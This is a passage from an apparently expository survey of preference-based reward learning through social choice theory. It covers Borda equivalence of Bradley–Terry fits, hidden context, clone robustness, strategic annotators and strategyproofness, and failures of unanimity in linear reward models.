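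Noothigattu and colleagues call this behaviour sensible because the merged data contain strong evidence that c is better than b and b is better than a. This is a good argument if everyone is estimating the same quality, but it is less persuasive if the two datasets come from communities with different values, because the merged ranking relies on a chain of comparisons that neither community made in full.

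When every pair is equally common, the Bradley–Terry fit cannot fail in this way, because total wins add across datasets. The Thurstone–Mosteller fit still can, and did in about 1.5% of random pairs of datasets with three responses. So the match with Borda depends on the logistic function.

### Hidden context

The theorem also applies when the conflicting judgments come from the same person. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but is not in the reward model's input. An annotator's identity is hidden context if developers pool the labels anonymously. The day of the week, a momentary lapse of attention, and the instructions the annotator was following can also be hidden context.

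An annotator in context z gives response y the utility u(y, z) and chooses the response with the higher utility. The reward model takes only y as input, so it is fitted to choice probabilities averaged over all contexts. By the theorem, the learned reward ranks responses by Borda score with contexts as the voters, so a person who judges by two standards on different days counts as two voters.

In their example, a company trains a chatbot to help students with college applications and asks its users which answers are helpful. Most of the users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US government grants for low-income students. The reward model does not know anyone's income. It therefore learns that information about the grants is unhelpful, and the chatbot stops offering it to the students who need it. (How much benefit such a ranking can lose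 is a question about utilities, which comparisons do not record.)

### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, in which the model gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version, it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for a normal distribution. In the other, it assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. For the normal version, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers y to z is

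$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y)-\mu(z)}{\sqrt{s(y)^2+s(z)^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training maximises the probability of the recorded choices, as before.

The spread measures disagreement rather than a shortage of data, so it need not shrink with more comparisons. It can be estimated in training from a response's results against different opponents. A response that is strongly preferred in some contexts and rejected in others will sometimes beat excellent opponents and sometimes lose to poor ones. Its win rate therefore changes little with the quality of the opponent, and the model can fit this pattern with a wider spread.

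The statistic r² is the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between responses. The rest comes from hidden context. A developer can take a low r² as a sign that people or instructions conflict, even if nobody recorded who labelled what.

The method's formula treats the scores of y and z as independent draws, although in a real comparison the same person judges both. As a result, no choice of means and spreads in the normal version can match the 19 annotators' three head-to-head counts. The method can show that people disagree about a response, but not which people agree with each other.

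### Helpful or harmless

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on language models using HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of conversations, each with two possible replies. Annotators chose the more helpful and honest reply for some conversations and the less harmful reply for others. A reward model trained on all the data does not receive the annotators' instruction as input, so the instruction is hidden context.

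At first, the models could predict the instruction from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness data were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The team therefore relabelled a random half of the data according to the opposite instruction, using GPT-3.5 instead of human annotators. When given the original annotators' instruction, GPT-3.5 agreed with them 63% of the time, about as often as researchers and annotators agreed in the original project.

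They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 as a reward model. The main test used 187 pairs of replies to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair contained one safe reply and one harmful reply. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the harmful reply higher. Helpfulness accuracy is how often the model agreed with annotators about which of two replies to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

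| Reward model | Training labels | Helpfulness accuracy | Jailbreak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpful | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Standard | Harmless | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| Standard | Both | 68.2% | 25.1% |
| Normal distribution, mean score | Both | 68.4% | 30.5% |
| Normal distribution, cautious score | Both | 66.4% | 20.3% |
| Ten-value distribution, mean score | Both | 66.2% | 32.1% |
| Ten-value distribution, cautious score | Both | 66.2% | 13.4% |

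The cautious score is the first percentile of a reply's score distribution, which the reply exceeds in 99% of contexts. It penalises replies that score well under one instruction and badly under the other. For example, one prompt asks for an encyclopedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The harmful reply has a higher mean score than the refusal, but its scores vary much more, so the refusal has the higher cautious score.

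The method also detected the conflict between the instructions. In the normal version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but 0.53 for the two combined. The ten-value version showed the same pattern, with r² values of 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, respectively.

The evidence for safer rewards is more mixed. Learning a distribution did not help by itself, since both versions did worse than the standard model when they used mean scores. The improvement came from the cautious score and was clear only for the ten-value version. That version preferred the harmful reply in about 25 of the 187 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model. The normal version preferred it in 38, and that smaller improvement could easily be chance. The experiment also scored existing replies instead of training a chatbot on the new rewards, so it does not show how a chatbot trained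 that way would behave.

The experiment also doesn't test the Borda theorem. The standard model's jailbreak rate when trained on both sets of labels, 25.1%, is about halfway between its rates when trained on each set alone, but most ways of combining the two instructions would give a rate somewhere in between. A separate simulation tested the theorem more directly. Its responses were numbers between 0 and 1, and a hidden coin flip decided whether those of 0.8 or higher were excellent or worthless. The standard model's rewards closely followed the Borda scores rather than the average utilities, and distributional preference learning correctly gave the responses above 0.8 a wide spread.

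### Later work

Since that 2023 study, researchers have developed other ways to represent disagreement. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also treats a response's score as a random quantity. It shows that the Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which the difference between two scores follows a logistic distribution with a fixed spread, so the standard method implicitly assumes the same amount of noise in every comparison.

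Other projects replace the single reward model with several. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that group annotators by demographics or past choices and fit a reward to each group. Another method looks for a small set of reward models whose combined votes match the pooled preference probabilities, without sorting the annotators first. Such a set can reproduce the 19 annotators' counts exactly, which no single reward can do. But different groups of people can produce identical pooled counts, so the reward models in the set need not correspond to any real group.

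Personalised reward models go further and infer part of the hidden context. They estimate a few numbers that describe a user from a handful of that user's choices, then use those numbers when scoring responses. In the college example, the chatbot could then recommend Pell Grants to the students who want to hear about them. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can also narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. When one response has to serve everyone, a developer still needs a rule for combining people's preferences.

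## Duplicate responses and strategic annotators

Even when annotators' preferences stay the same, a developer can change the learned rewards by adding a redundant response, and annotators can change them by answering dishonestly. Borda scores are sensitive to both, so Bradley–Terry rewards are too.

### Adding a slightly worse copy

Suppose the developer adds C′, a slightly clumsier rewording of C, to the 19-annotator example, and everyone places it just below C.

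| Response | Borda total without C′ | Borda total with C′ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 25 |
| B | 21 | 30 |
| C | 20 | 39 |
| C′ | – | 20 |

C now wins by nine points, although nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C. A and B each gain nine votes from the people who already preferred them to C. C gains 19 because everyone prefers it to its copy, C′. B's fitted Bradley–Terry reward falls from 0.14 to 0.08, while C's rises from 0.07 to 0.59. C′ gets the lowest reward of the four, −0.47, even though its text is nearly the same as that of C, which gets the highest.

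Exact copies of C have a weaker effect. If annotators split evenly between C and each copy, every copy adds 9 points to B and 9.5 to C, so B and C tie after two copies and C leads after three. B leads C only while A makes up more than a fifth of the responses.

Adding a copy of one response can also make a different response win. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) describes a population in which response a has the highest Borda score, ahead of b and c. Annotators choose b over c 64% of the time, but choose a over c only 45% of the time. Adding an exact copy of c therefore helps b more than it helps a, and b takes first place.

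In voting theory, candidates are *clones* if no voter ranks any other candidate between them. Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987 that adding or removing clones should not affect which of the other candidates wins, and he designed ranked pairs to meet this condition. Plurality fails it because clones split their supporters' first places, so adding them can hurt a candidate, whereas under Borda it can help. Copeland can also fail it. If X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, all three tie, but adding a slightly worse copy of Z gives Y a second win and leaves X with one. In the 19-annotator example, C beats every rival with or without C′, so every Condorcet-consistent rule elects it both times.

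Language models often produce near-copies because, as Halpern and colleagues explain, a model's probability tends to concentrate on a few kinds of answer. Repeated sampling therefore gives the same answer with different wording, order or length. The number of versions of an answer that annotators see then depends on sampling and filtering as well as on preferences.

Public leaderboards have a similar problem, because a company can enter several near-identical models and advertise the best result. In simulations, *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* found that an extra copy could raise a model's best rank substantially on some leaderboards, but much less on others, including the text leaderboard. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) proposes a lottery-based ranking method that is unaffected by copies no better than the original, such as C′.

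### Giving crowded responses less weight

Merging identical responses before training is easy. Near-copies are harder, because any cutoff for merging them treats two responses just inside it very differently from two just outside. Procaccia and colleagues therefore ask for a reward that changes gradually. Reward learning is *robust to approximate clones* if, for any set of responses and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding a response y′ within ε of an existing response y has two effects:

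- The new rewards of y and y′ differ by at most δ.
- The reward of every existing response changes by at most δ.

The definition assumes enough data to know the true preference probabilities. Standard Bradley–Terry training fails it even when y′ is an exact copy.

Their alternative changes how much each comparison counts. It has four steps:

1. Represent each response as a point in a space S, for example with an embedding, which turns text into a list of numbers.
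2. Give each response y a weight w(y), equal to the share of S that lies closer to y than to any other response in the dataset.
3. Multiply the loss for each pair by the weights of both responses.
4. Add the usual small penalty on large rewards, also weighted.

The resulting loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_w(r) = -\sum_{y \neq z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2.$$

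For example, suppose S is a square with sides of length 1, and three responses at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) have weights 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If we add a near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1), the copy gets a weight of 0.395 and the third response's weight drops to 0.025. Their combined weight is 0.42, close to the third response's original 0.375, and the other two weights fall only slightly.

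The weighted loss ranks responses by a weighted Borda score, the sum of w(z)P(y≻z) over all responses z, with y tied against itself. The influence of each z therefore depends on how much of the space it represents, not on how often the generator produces similar responses. If the responses are spread evenly, the weighted and standard methods give the same result.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted loss is robust to approximate clones if each annotator's true reward changes at most in proportion to the distance between responses. Annotators must therefore be almost indifferent between very close responses, so the proof doesn't cover C′, which all 19 annotators rank below C. If A and B each have a weight of one third and C and C′ share the remaining third equally, C still wins, with a weighted score of 0.60 to B's 0.54. C overtakes B once 11 of the 19 annotators prefer C to C′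 under the standard loss, and once 12 do under the weighted loss. Counting comparisons between near-copies as ties would make B win again, but would discard the information that C is the better wording.

The team also ran a small test in which GPT-4o mini wrote answers to the prompt "Describe Paris" and simulated annotators who valued food, art and romance to different degrees. Adding near-copies of answers changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art under standard training, but barely affected the rewards under weighted training. The test used one prompt, simulated annotators and copies chosen to distort the results, so it does not show how often copies distort real reward models.

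### Which responses count as close?

The guarantee depends on how well distance between embeddings reflects differences between answers. Two answers that differ by the word "not" can have similar embeddings, and two equally correct answers in different styles may be far apart. The weights also depend on the choice of S. In the Paris test, S was a cube in the embedding space, and the weights were partly determined by regions of it that correspond to no text anyone would write, which make up most of the cube. The team got similar results with the other choices of S it tried.

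*Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) gives an idea of how much such choices matter. It studied models that pick from a list of options, and treated two options as copies if their similarity was above 0.50 on a scale where 1 means identical direction:

| Treatment of the embeddings | Similarity of paraphrases | Similarity of distinct options |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Subtract the average over the whole dataset | 0.93 | 0.46 |
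| Subtract the average over the question's own options | 0.19 | −0.29 |

The same threshold classifies everything in the first row as a copy and nothing in the last row as one. It separates the two groups correctly only in the middle row, and by a narrow margin. The weighted loss has no threshold, but it relies on distances in the same kind of space.

### Changing the result by misreporting

Now suppose the responses are fixed, but two of the six annotators who rank C≻B≻A report C≻A≻B instead. C, their first choice, then wins. Each of them lies about only one comparison, so two false answers out of 57 are enough.

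Supporters of B can do the same. If two of the four annotators who rank B≻C≻A respond by reporting B≻A≻C, A wins, although ten of the 19 annotators truly rank it last:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest rankings | 16 | 21 | 20 |
| Two supporters of C move A up | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Two supporters of B also move A up | 20 | 19 | 18 |

Siththaranjan and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that reward training gives annotators this incentive because it ranks by Borda score. An and Du suggest that Condorcet-consistent rules would be harder to manipulate. That may be true on average, but the same lie works against minimax, ranked pairs and Kemeny here. When everyone is honest, C is the Condorcet winner. If two annotators report B≻A≻C instead of B≻C≻A, A beats C 11 to 8, which creates a cycle. The weakest majority in the cycle is C's one-vote win over B, so all three rules elect B.

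### Can any rule remove the incentive to lie?

A rule is *strategyproof* if no annotator can ever get a better result by misreporting. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite, in independent work published in 1975, proved that if a rule does not use chance, accepts every possible profile and can elect at least three different responses, it is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is closely related to Arrow's theorem, but it concerns the winner rather than the full ranking.

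The theorem guarantees only that a profitable lie exists in some profile. Such profiles may be rare, and annotators may be unable to recognise them. The two supporters of C in the example had to know that B was narrowly ahead and that moving A up would not make A win.

More rules are strategyproof when chance is allowed. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, showed that any strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a lottery over two types of simpler rule: those in which only one person's ranking affects the result, and those in which only two fixed responses can win. If there are at least three responses and the rule must also respect unanimity, it must be a *random dictatorship*, which draws one annotator at random and picks that person's first choice.

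Annotators can't gain by lying under random dictatorship, because the rule selects the first choice of one randomly drawn annotator, and naming another response would only keep that annotator from getting their favorite. But with the 19 annotators, it picks A 37% of the time and B and C 32% each, so A, the Condorcet loser, is the most likely winner.

Another strategyproof lottery, much closer to reward training, draws two responses and one annotator at random and produces whichever of the two the annotator prefers. Each response then appears in proportion to its Borda total, which gives A 28%, B 37% and C 35%. If two supporters of C falsely put A above B, C's chance stays the same and they get A more often in place of B, which they prefer to A. The incentive to lie appears when training concentrates on the response with the highest Borda score, because a small change in the totals can then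 change the winner. However, the lottery fails unanimity. It sometimes produces a response that everyone thinks is worse than another, because the better one was not drawn.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove a similar result for RLHF. They assume that preferences are linear in known features, that the model chooses between two given options, and that it is asked the same questions in use as in training. Under these assumptions, the trained model's average effect on each person's welfare is the same as if it answered every question by picking an annotator at random and copying their choice. If annotators make no random errors, RLHF is then strategyproof. However, a chatbot has far more than two possible responses, and training often makes it favor those with the highest rewards.

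### Paid and volunteer annotators

The theorems are about people who care how the model turns out, and a paid annotator who rates hundreds of responses for a company may not care. An annotator who doesn't has more reason to hurry, or to guess what the quality checkers expect, than to push the model toward a favourite answer. For paid work, the payment scheme therefore probably matters more than the voting rule.

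*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two older payment schemes, peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum, that can reward honest reports even when nobody can check the answer. Other schemes charge each participant for the cost their reports impose on everyone else. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) proves that under such payments, the error in the learned preferences limits how much anyone can gain by lying, and this error shrinks with more comparisons.

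Volunteers and ordinary users are more likely to care about the result, for instance because they want a chatbot to favour their political views, and they can coordinate. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that no reasonable deterministic rule removes their incentive to lie. Random dictatorship does remove it, but someone who opens ten accounts gets ten chances of being drawn. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) also proves that once people may be indifferent between options, no version of random dictatorship is both efficient and strategyproof, even if the strategyproofness requirement is much weaker.

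Developers can also screen volunteers. *Users as Annotators* (2025) uses known differences in quality between models to decide how much weight to give each user's choices. This can filter out careless answers, but it might also give less weight to people who honestly prefer the weaker model's style.

### The price of strategyproof preference learning

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study annotators who want the final policy to serve their own interests. Each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features. They show that two existing methods designed for diverse preferences are open to manipulation, and one of their examples needs only two people and two responses:

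| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Total reward for both people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Response b | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

The first person cares only about feature 1 and the second only about feature 2. If both are honest, a method that maximises total reward picks a. If the first person pretends to dislike feature 2 as much as the second person likes it, their reported preferences about that feature cancel out and the method picks b. The first person's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second person's falls from 0.5 to zero. With other features and preferences, a single dishonest annotator can eliminate almost all of the achievable benefit.

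Fully preventing strategic misreporting also lowers the average reward a method can guarantee. Kleine Buening and colleagues reduce the problem to voting and apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that, with k annotators, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case. More data cannot raise this limit, because the loss comes from the rule and not from errors in estimating preferences.

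They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof, called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum-likelihood estimates). It fits a separate reward to each annotator's comparisons, with a range of plausible values for each feature's weight. It then takes the median across annotators for each feature and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable plausible medians. The median limits exaggeration because an annotator whose weight for a feature is already above the median cannot raise the median by reporting a higher weight.

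For this to work, the policy must be able to adjust each feature independently of the others, but real features are often linked, as when a more detailed answer is also longer. If the features can be adjusted independently, the most an annotator can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per person, so four times as many comparisons halve this bound. The bound also depends on how well each annotator's comparisons cover the policies that training could produce.

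When everyone is honest, the loss in average reward, ignoring constants and logarithms, is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

The first term is the loss from using a median instead of an average, and the second comes from estimating each person's reward. Adding annotators reduces the first term but increases the second unless each person also makes more comparisons. If the number of annotators doubles, each would need to make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term constant, for eight times as many in total. The first term shrinks only if the median approaches the average as annotators are added. If a fifth of people care strongly about a feature and the rest don't care at all, the median is zero however many people take part.

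Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible total welfare. This happens when a few people feel strongly about something and almost everyone else leans slightly the other way, because the lottery doesn't account for how much people care. When they estimated real people's preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the achievable welfare in each case. Some of the 2,387 annotators in the chatbot data would have been worse off under random dictatorship than if the model had chosen at random, but the same was true under RLHF and under the policy that maximised total welfare.

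### Matching the population's first choices

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to approximate random dictatorship using only pooled comparisons. They cannot reproduce it exactly because groups with identical head-to-head counts can have different first choices.

The counts do set an upper limit on each response's share of first places. Everyone who ranks y first votes for y in every contest, so the share cannot exceed y's worst head-to-head result:

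$$u(y) = \min_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z).$$

The method makes each response's probability proportional to this limit. For the 19 annotators, it gives:

| Response | True share of first places | Upper limit u | Probability in the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37% | 37% | 27% |
| B | 32% | 47% | 35% |
| C | 32% | 53% | 38% |

Kim and colleagues introduce two axioms for policies of this kind. One, *population-proportional alignment*, requires each response's probability to be at least some positive fraction α of its share of first places, where α can depend on the profile. Here A gets a probability of 27% and has 37% of first places, so α is 0.73. No method that uses only pairwise data can guarantee an α above 2/m for every profile with m responses, so the guarantee weakens as the number of responses grows.

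*Population-bounded manipulability* limits how much probability a group can gain for its favourite by lying. Under this method, a group with a share w of the population cannot raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2. For the six annotators who prefer C, this limit is about 66%, but using the actual head-to-head counts gives a tighter limit of 43%. If two of the six report C≻A≻B, the lie that made C win under Borda, C's probability falls from 38% to 36% because the lie raises the limit for A. If all six report it, C's probability rises only to 40%.

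The method also ignores C′. Nobody prefers C′ to C, so C′ has a limit of zero and the other probabilities stay the same. But if annotators split evenly between C and an exact copy of it, each has a limit of 50%, and together they get 54% of the probability instead of the 38% that C had alone. Compared with the weighted Bradley–Terry loss, the method handles an obviously worse copy better and an equally good copy worse.

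Proportional alignment conflicts with Condorcet consistency, since a policy that always produces the Condorcet winner never produces the favourites of people who prefer another response. Kim and colleagues let developers choose a compromise by setting τ, with each response's probability proportional to u(y)·exp(τu(y)). At τ = 0 this is the original method. As τ grows, the policy concentrates on the response with the highest limit u(y), which is the minimax winner and therefore the Condorcet winner when there is one. With the 19 annotators, τ = 10 gives C a probability of about 60%.

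They tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, drawing 100,000 pairwise comparisons in each of 50 runs. Films chosen by standard reward training and by Nash learning, which aims for a maximal lottery, beat a random film about 77% of the time, but both methods had an α of zero. The proportional method at τ = 0 won 60% of the time with an α of 0.49, and raising τ moved both figures smoothly toward those of the other two methods. The win rate against a random film is a Borda score, which reward training is designed to maximise, so the 17-point difference is weaker evidence against the proportional method than it seems. Lying gained a group's favourite film an average of 6.1 percentage points under reward training, 1.2 under Nash learning, and 0.09 under the proportional method at τ = 1.

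The results with language models were less clear. A small model trained on 1,000 simulated people to answer questions about favourite colours showed the predicted trade-off. At τ = 0, it beat its untrained version 62% of the time, with an α of 0.09. With direct preference optimization, it did so 86% of the time, with an α of zero. On a more realistic set of instructions, win rates mostly differed little between the methods. GPT-4.1 both supplied the preferences and classified the responses in that test, which Kim and colleagues say added noise.

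### Do real annotators misreport?

A strategic answer is hard to recognise because the ranking C≻A≻B looks the same whether or not the annotator actually prefers B to A. The studies of strategyproof learning described here prove that an incentive to misreport exists or simulate people who act on it, so they show how much damage misreporting could do but not how often it happens.

*Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed ChatGPT users and found that their feedback was mostly about how well it performed, with fewer comments about bias or other social concerns. This suggests that most of them were not trying to steer the model's values, though users who were might not say so in a survey.

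Experiments with wrong labels give a rough idea of how much dishonesty a reward model can tolerate. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly swapping the preferred and rejected responses in some pairs. The average reward gap between the two responses halved when 16% of pairs were mislabeled for a small model, and 33% for a larger one. Random errors mostly cancel out, but strategic annotators all push in the same direction and can concentrate on close contests. In the 19-annotator example, false answers to 3.5% of the comparisons changed the winner.

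A developer could test for strategic answers by telling a random half of the volunteers how their rankings will affect the model, and telling the other half that theirs will not be used. If the first half ranked their favourite's closest rival last more often than the second, they would probably be doing it to influence the result.

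## Reward models that generalise and the loss of unanimity

Bradley–Terry training satisfies unanimity, as the Borda count does, when it can set each response's reward separately. A real reward model computes every reward with the same parameters, which lets it score responses that nobody has compared. Raising one response's reward then changes the rewards of others, and the model can rank z above y even though every annotator prefers y to z.

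### Responses as points, rewards as directions

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, introduced a simple model of this situation called *linear social choice*. Each response c is a point x_c in d-dimensional space, and its coordinates are its features. A reward is a direction θ in the same space, with one weight per feature, and gives c the score

$$r_\theta(c) = \langle \theta, x_c \rangle = \theta_1 x_{c,1} + \dots + \theta_d x_{c,d}.$$

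Each annotator also has a direction and ranks responses by the scores that direction gives them. Training must produce a single θ from the rankings alone. A comparison of a with b depends only on the vector x_a − x_b, so each comparison also has a direction and a length.

The linear model describes a reward model in which engineers train only the new last layer and keep the rest of the language model fixed. As Halpern and colleagues explain, many projects train the other layers too, so the linear model is a convenient special case.

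A linear reward cannot produce every ranking. Suppose the only feature in the 19-annotator example is length, and A, B and C have lengths 0, 1 and 2. Any linear reward based on length ranks them either C≻B≻A or A≻B≻C, so B can never come first. The Bradley–Terry fit puts C 0.14 above B and B 0.14 above A. The winner changes from B, the Borda winner, to C, the Condorcet winner, but only because B's length is between those of A and C.

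Ten of the 19 annotators have rankings that length alone can't explain. Ge and colleagues rule out such rankings by assuming that the features are rich enough for every annotator's ranking to match some θ.

### How a fit can overrule everyone

For a loss function ℓ, training chooses the θ that minimises

$$\sum_{a \neq b} n_{a \succ b}\, \ell\big(r_\theta(b) - r_\theta(a)\big),$$

where n_{a≻b} is the number of annotators who prefer a to b. Ge and colleagues prove that the result can violate both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. The theorem covers every nonnegative ℓ that somewhere falls below ℓ(0) and is either strictly convex or both convex and nondecreasing. The logistic loss behind the Bradley–Terry model meets these conditions, and so do the hinge and exponential losses. Collecting a complete ranking from every annotator does not prevent the failure.

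Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, give a simpler illustration with one annotator and three responses. Suppose the annotator's direction is (0.5, 1) and the responses are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.1, 0.1). The annotator scores them 0.5, 0 and 0.05, and so ranks them a≻c≻b. Now require θ to have length 1 and minimise the Bradley–Terry loss:

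| θ | Gap, a over b | Gap, a over c | Gap, c over b | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator's direction, (0.447, 0.894) | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 1.68 |
| Best fit, (0.998, 0.055) | 1.00 | 1.09 | −0.09 | 1.34 |

The best fit ranks b above c, although the only annotator prefers c. Since b and c are 0.14 apart, no θ of length 1 can separate their rewards by more than that, and ranking them correctly barely lowers the loss. The options in the other two comparisons are much further apart, mainly along the first feature, so putting nearly all the weight on that feature lowers the loss more.

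Hollender and Kraiczy describe the length limit as a "budget". Comparison directions that are common or long have the most influence on how training allocates it. In this example, the fit ranks all three responses correctly once the limit on θ's length exceeds about 4.3.

Ordinary reward training sets no such limit, but disagreement among annotators has a similar effect. If some prefer a to b and others prefer b to a, a large reward gap in either direction produces a high training loss. Ge and colleagues base their counterexample on three responses, a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). Suppose two annotators have the direction (1, 2) and rank them a≻b≻c, while a third has the direction (−1, 0) and ranks them c≻b≻a.

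The annotators split 2 to 1 on every comparison, so the loss would be lowest if all three reward gaps were log 2, or about 0.69. They can't all be, because the gap between a and c is the sum of the other two. The best compromise is a gap of 0.47 between neighbours and 0.94 between a and c, which θ = (0.47, 0) gives. The second feature gets no weight, although two annotators value it highly and the third doesn't mind it.

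All three annotators prefer a response at (−1, 1) to c, but the fitted reward puts it 0.47 below c. If this pair appeared once in a dataset that repeated the three contested comparisons on a thousand other prompts, it would hardly change θ, and the model would predict that only 39% of annotators prefer the response at (−1, 1) to c.

The original proof uses a single set of responses and adds a near-copy of each. Hollender and Kraiczy note that one copy is enough. If we add c′ at (−0.01, 0.01), all three annotators prefer it to c, but the fitted model scores it 0.0012 lower. In such a small set the reversal must be tiny, because a unanimous comparison between responses farther apart would pull θ far enough to correct the order.

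In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) say that a slip in the published proof can be corrected. The proof places c′ at (−ε, δε), with δ below 1, and gives the larger group the direction (1, 1). That group would then prefer c to c′, so the preference for c′ would not be unanimous. The direction (1, 2/δ) produces the intended ranking, and the theorem still holds.

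Halpern and colleagues consider unanimity worth studying, even though large groups rarely agree completely, because a reward that violates it fails to reflect the strongest possible consensus. Even plurality and veto, which can tie two alternatives when everyone prefers the same one, never rank the other higher.

Hollender and Kraiczy apply the theorem to written principles instead of people. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model compares responses according to a list of principles, and each principle can count as a voter. If the principles are helpfulness and low toxicity, a violation of unanimity means that a response gets a higher reward than another that is more helpful and less toxic.

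### Why majorities are not enough

One possible remedy is to replace each split vote with its majority label before fitting. Ge and colleagues show that this restores pairwise majority consistency whenever a linear reward can produce the majority ranking, but it does not restore unanimity. They prove that no rule can guarantee unanimity if it uses only the direction of each majority and must return a linear reward.

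The proof uses nine responses with four features. Eight of the responses have a single nonzero feature, equal to 1 or −1, and the ninth, c\*, has the value 1/5 for all four. For any weights θ, one of the eight gets a reward equal to the largest absolute weight, while c\* gets at most four fifths of that, so c\* can never come first. But if five annotators all rank c\* second and no more than two of them share a first choice, c\* beats every other response by a majority.

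The rule must therefore rank some response w above c\*. For every possible w, Ge and colleagues construct five annotators who produce the same majorities, all rank c\* second, and never rank w first. All five therefore prefer c\* to w, but because the majorities are the same, the rule returns the same reward and still ranks w above c\*.

Taking account of the size of each majority isn't always enough to guarantee unanimity either. A linear version of the Kemeny rule considers only the rankings a linear reward can produce and picks the one with the fewest disagreements with voters. Like the ordinary Kemeny rule, it satisfies pairwise majority consistency and remains consistent when groups merge, but it can violate unanimity, which the ordinary rule never does.

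### Leximax Copeland

The solution of Ge and colleagues is to impose unanimity as a constraint. Their rule, *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*, fills the ranking from the top:

1. Count each response's majority wins, which is its Copeland score, and list every pair on which all annotators agree.
2. Go through the unplaced responses from the highest Copeland score down. For each one, check whether some θ puts it in the next position, keeps the positions already filled, and orders every unanimous pair correctly.
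3. Place the first response that passes, then return to step 2 until the ranking is complete.

Each check solves a linear program to find a θ with r(a) ≥ r(b) + 1 for every pair whose order is already settled as a above b. The number of checks grows with the square of the number of responses.

The rule satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. A response that most annotators rank first always wins, and moving the winner up in someone's ranking never makes it lose. Like the ordinary Copeland rule, it can produce the same ranking for two separate groups of annotators but a different one when the groups are combined.

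The guarantee depends on the assumption that every annotator's ranking matches some linear reward. Any annotator's direction then orders all the unanimous pairs correctly, so at least one suitable θ exists. Nasipuri and colleagues object that testing the assumption requires collecting complete rankings. If the assumption is false, there may be no θ that orders every unanimous pair correctly, in which case the rule returns nothing.

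The rule needs only the majorities and the unanimous pairs, not complete rankings, and Ge and colleagues suggest estimating these from samples. Majorities are easier to estimate than unanimity, because one careless click removes a pair from the unanimous list and the people in a small sample may agree by chance. The rule also determines only the order of the responses. The reward gaps come from the arbitrary 1 in the linear program, and policy training is sensitive to those gaps, so a developer would have to set them in some other way.

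### Larger reward models

A more flexible reward model does not always avoid the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, Bradley–Terry training can still violate both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency, even with only two features and three annotators.

In their construction, two annotators care only about the first feature and one cares only about the second. In all but one pair, the response with more of the first feature has less of the second, and the decrease is larger than the increase. The majority prefers the response with more of the first feature, so the fitted reward rises as the sum of the two features falls. The responses are chosen so that the negative of that sum gives the lowest possible loss. There are also enough of them to rule out every other polynomial of degree d, which takes d(d+1) + 2 responses, or 112 for degree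 10. In the remaining pair, one response has slightly more of both features. All three annotators prefer it, but the fitted reward ranks it lower.

Hollender and Kraiczy also prove that unanimity can fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The result holds for any fixed width of at least two, given a suitable limit on the size of the parameters. They conjecture that it extends to deeper networks and to transformers of a fixed size.

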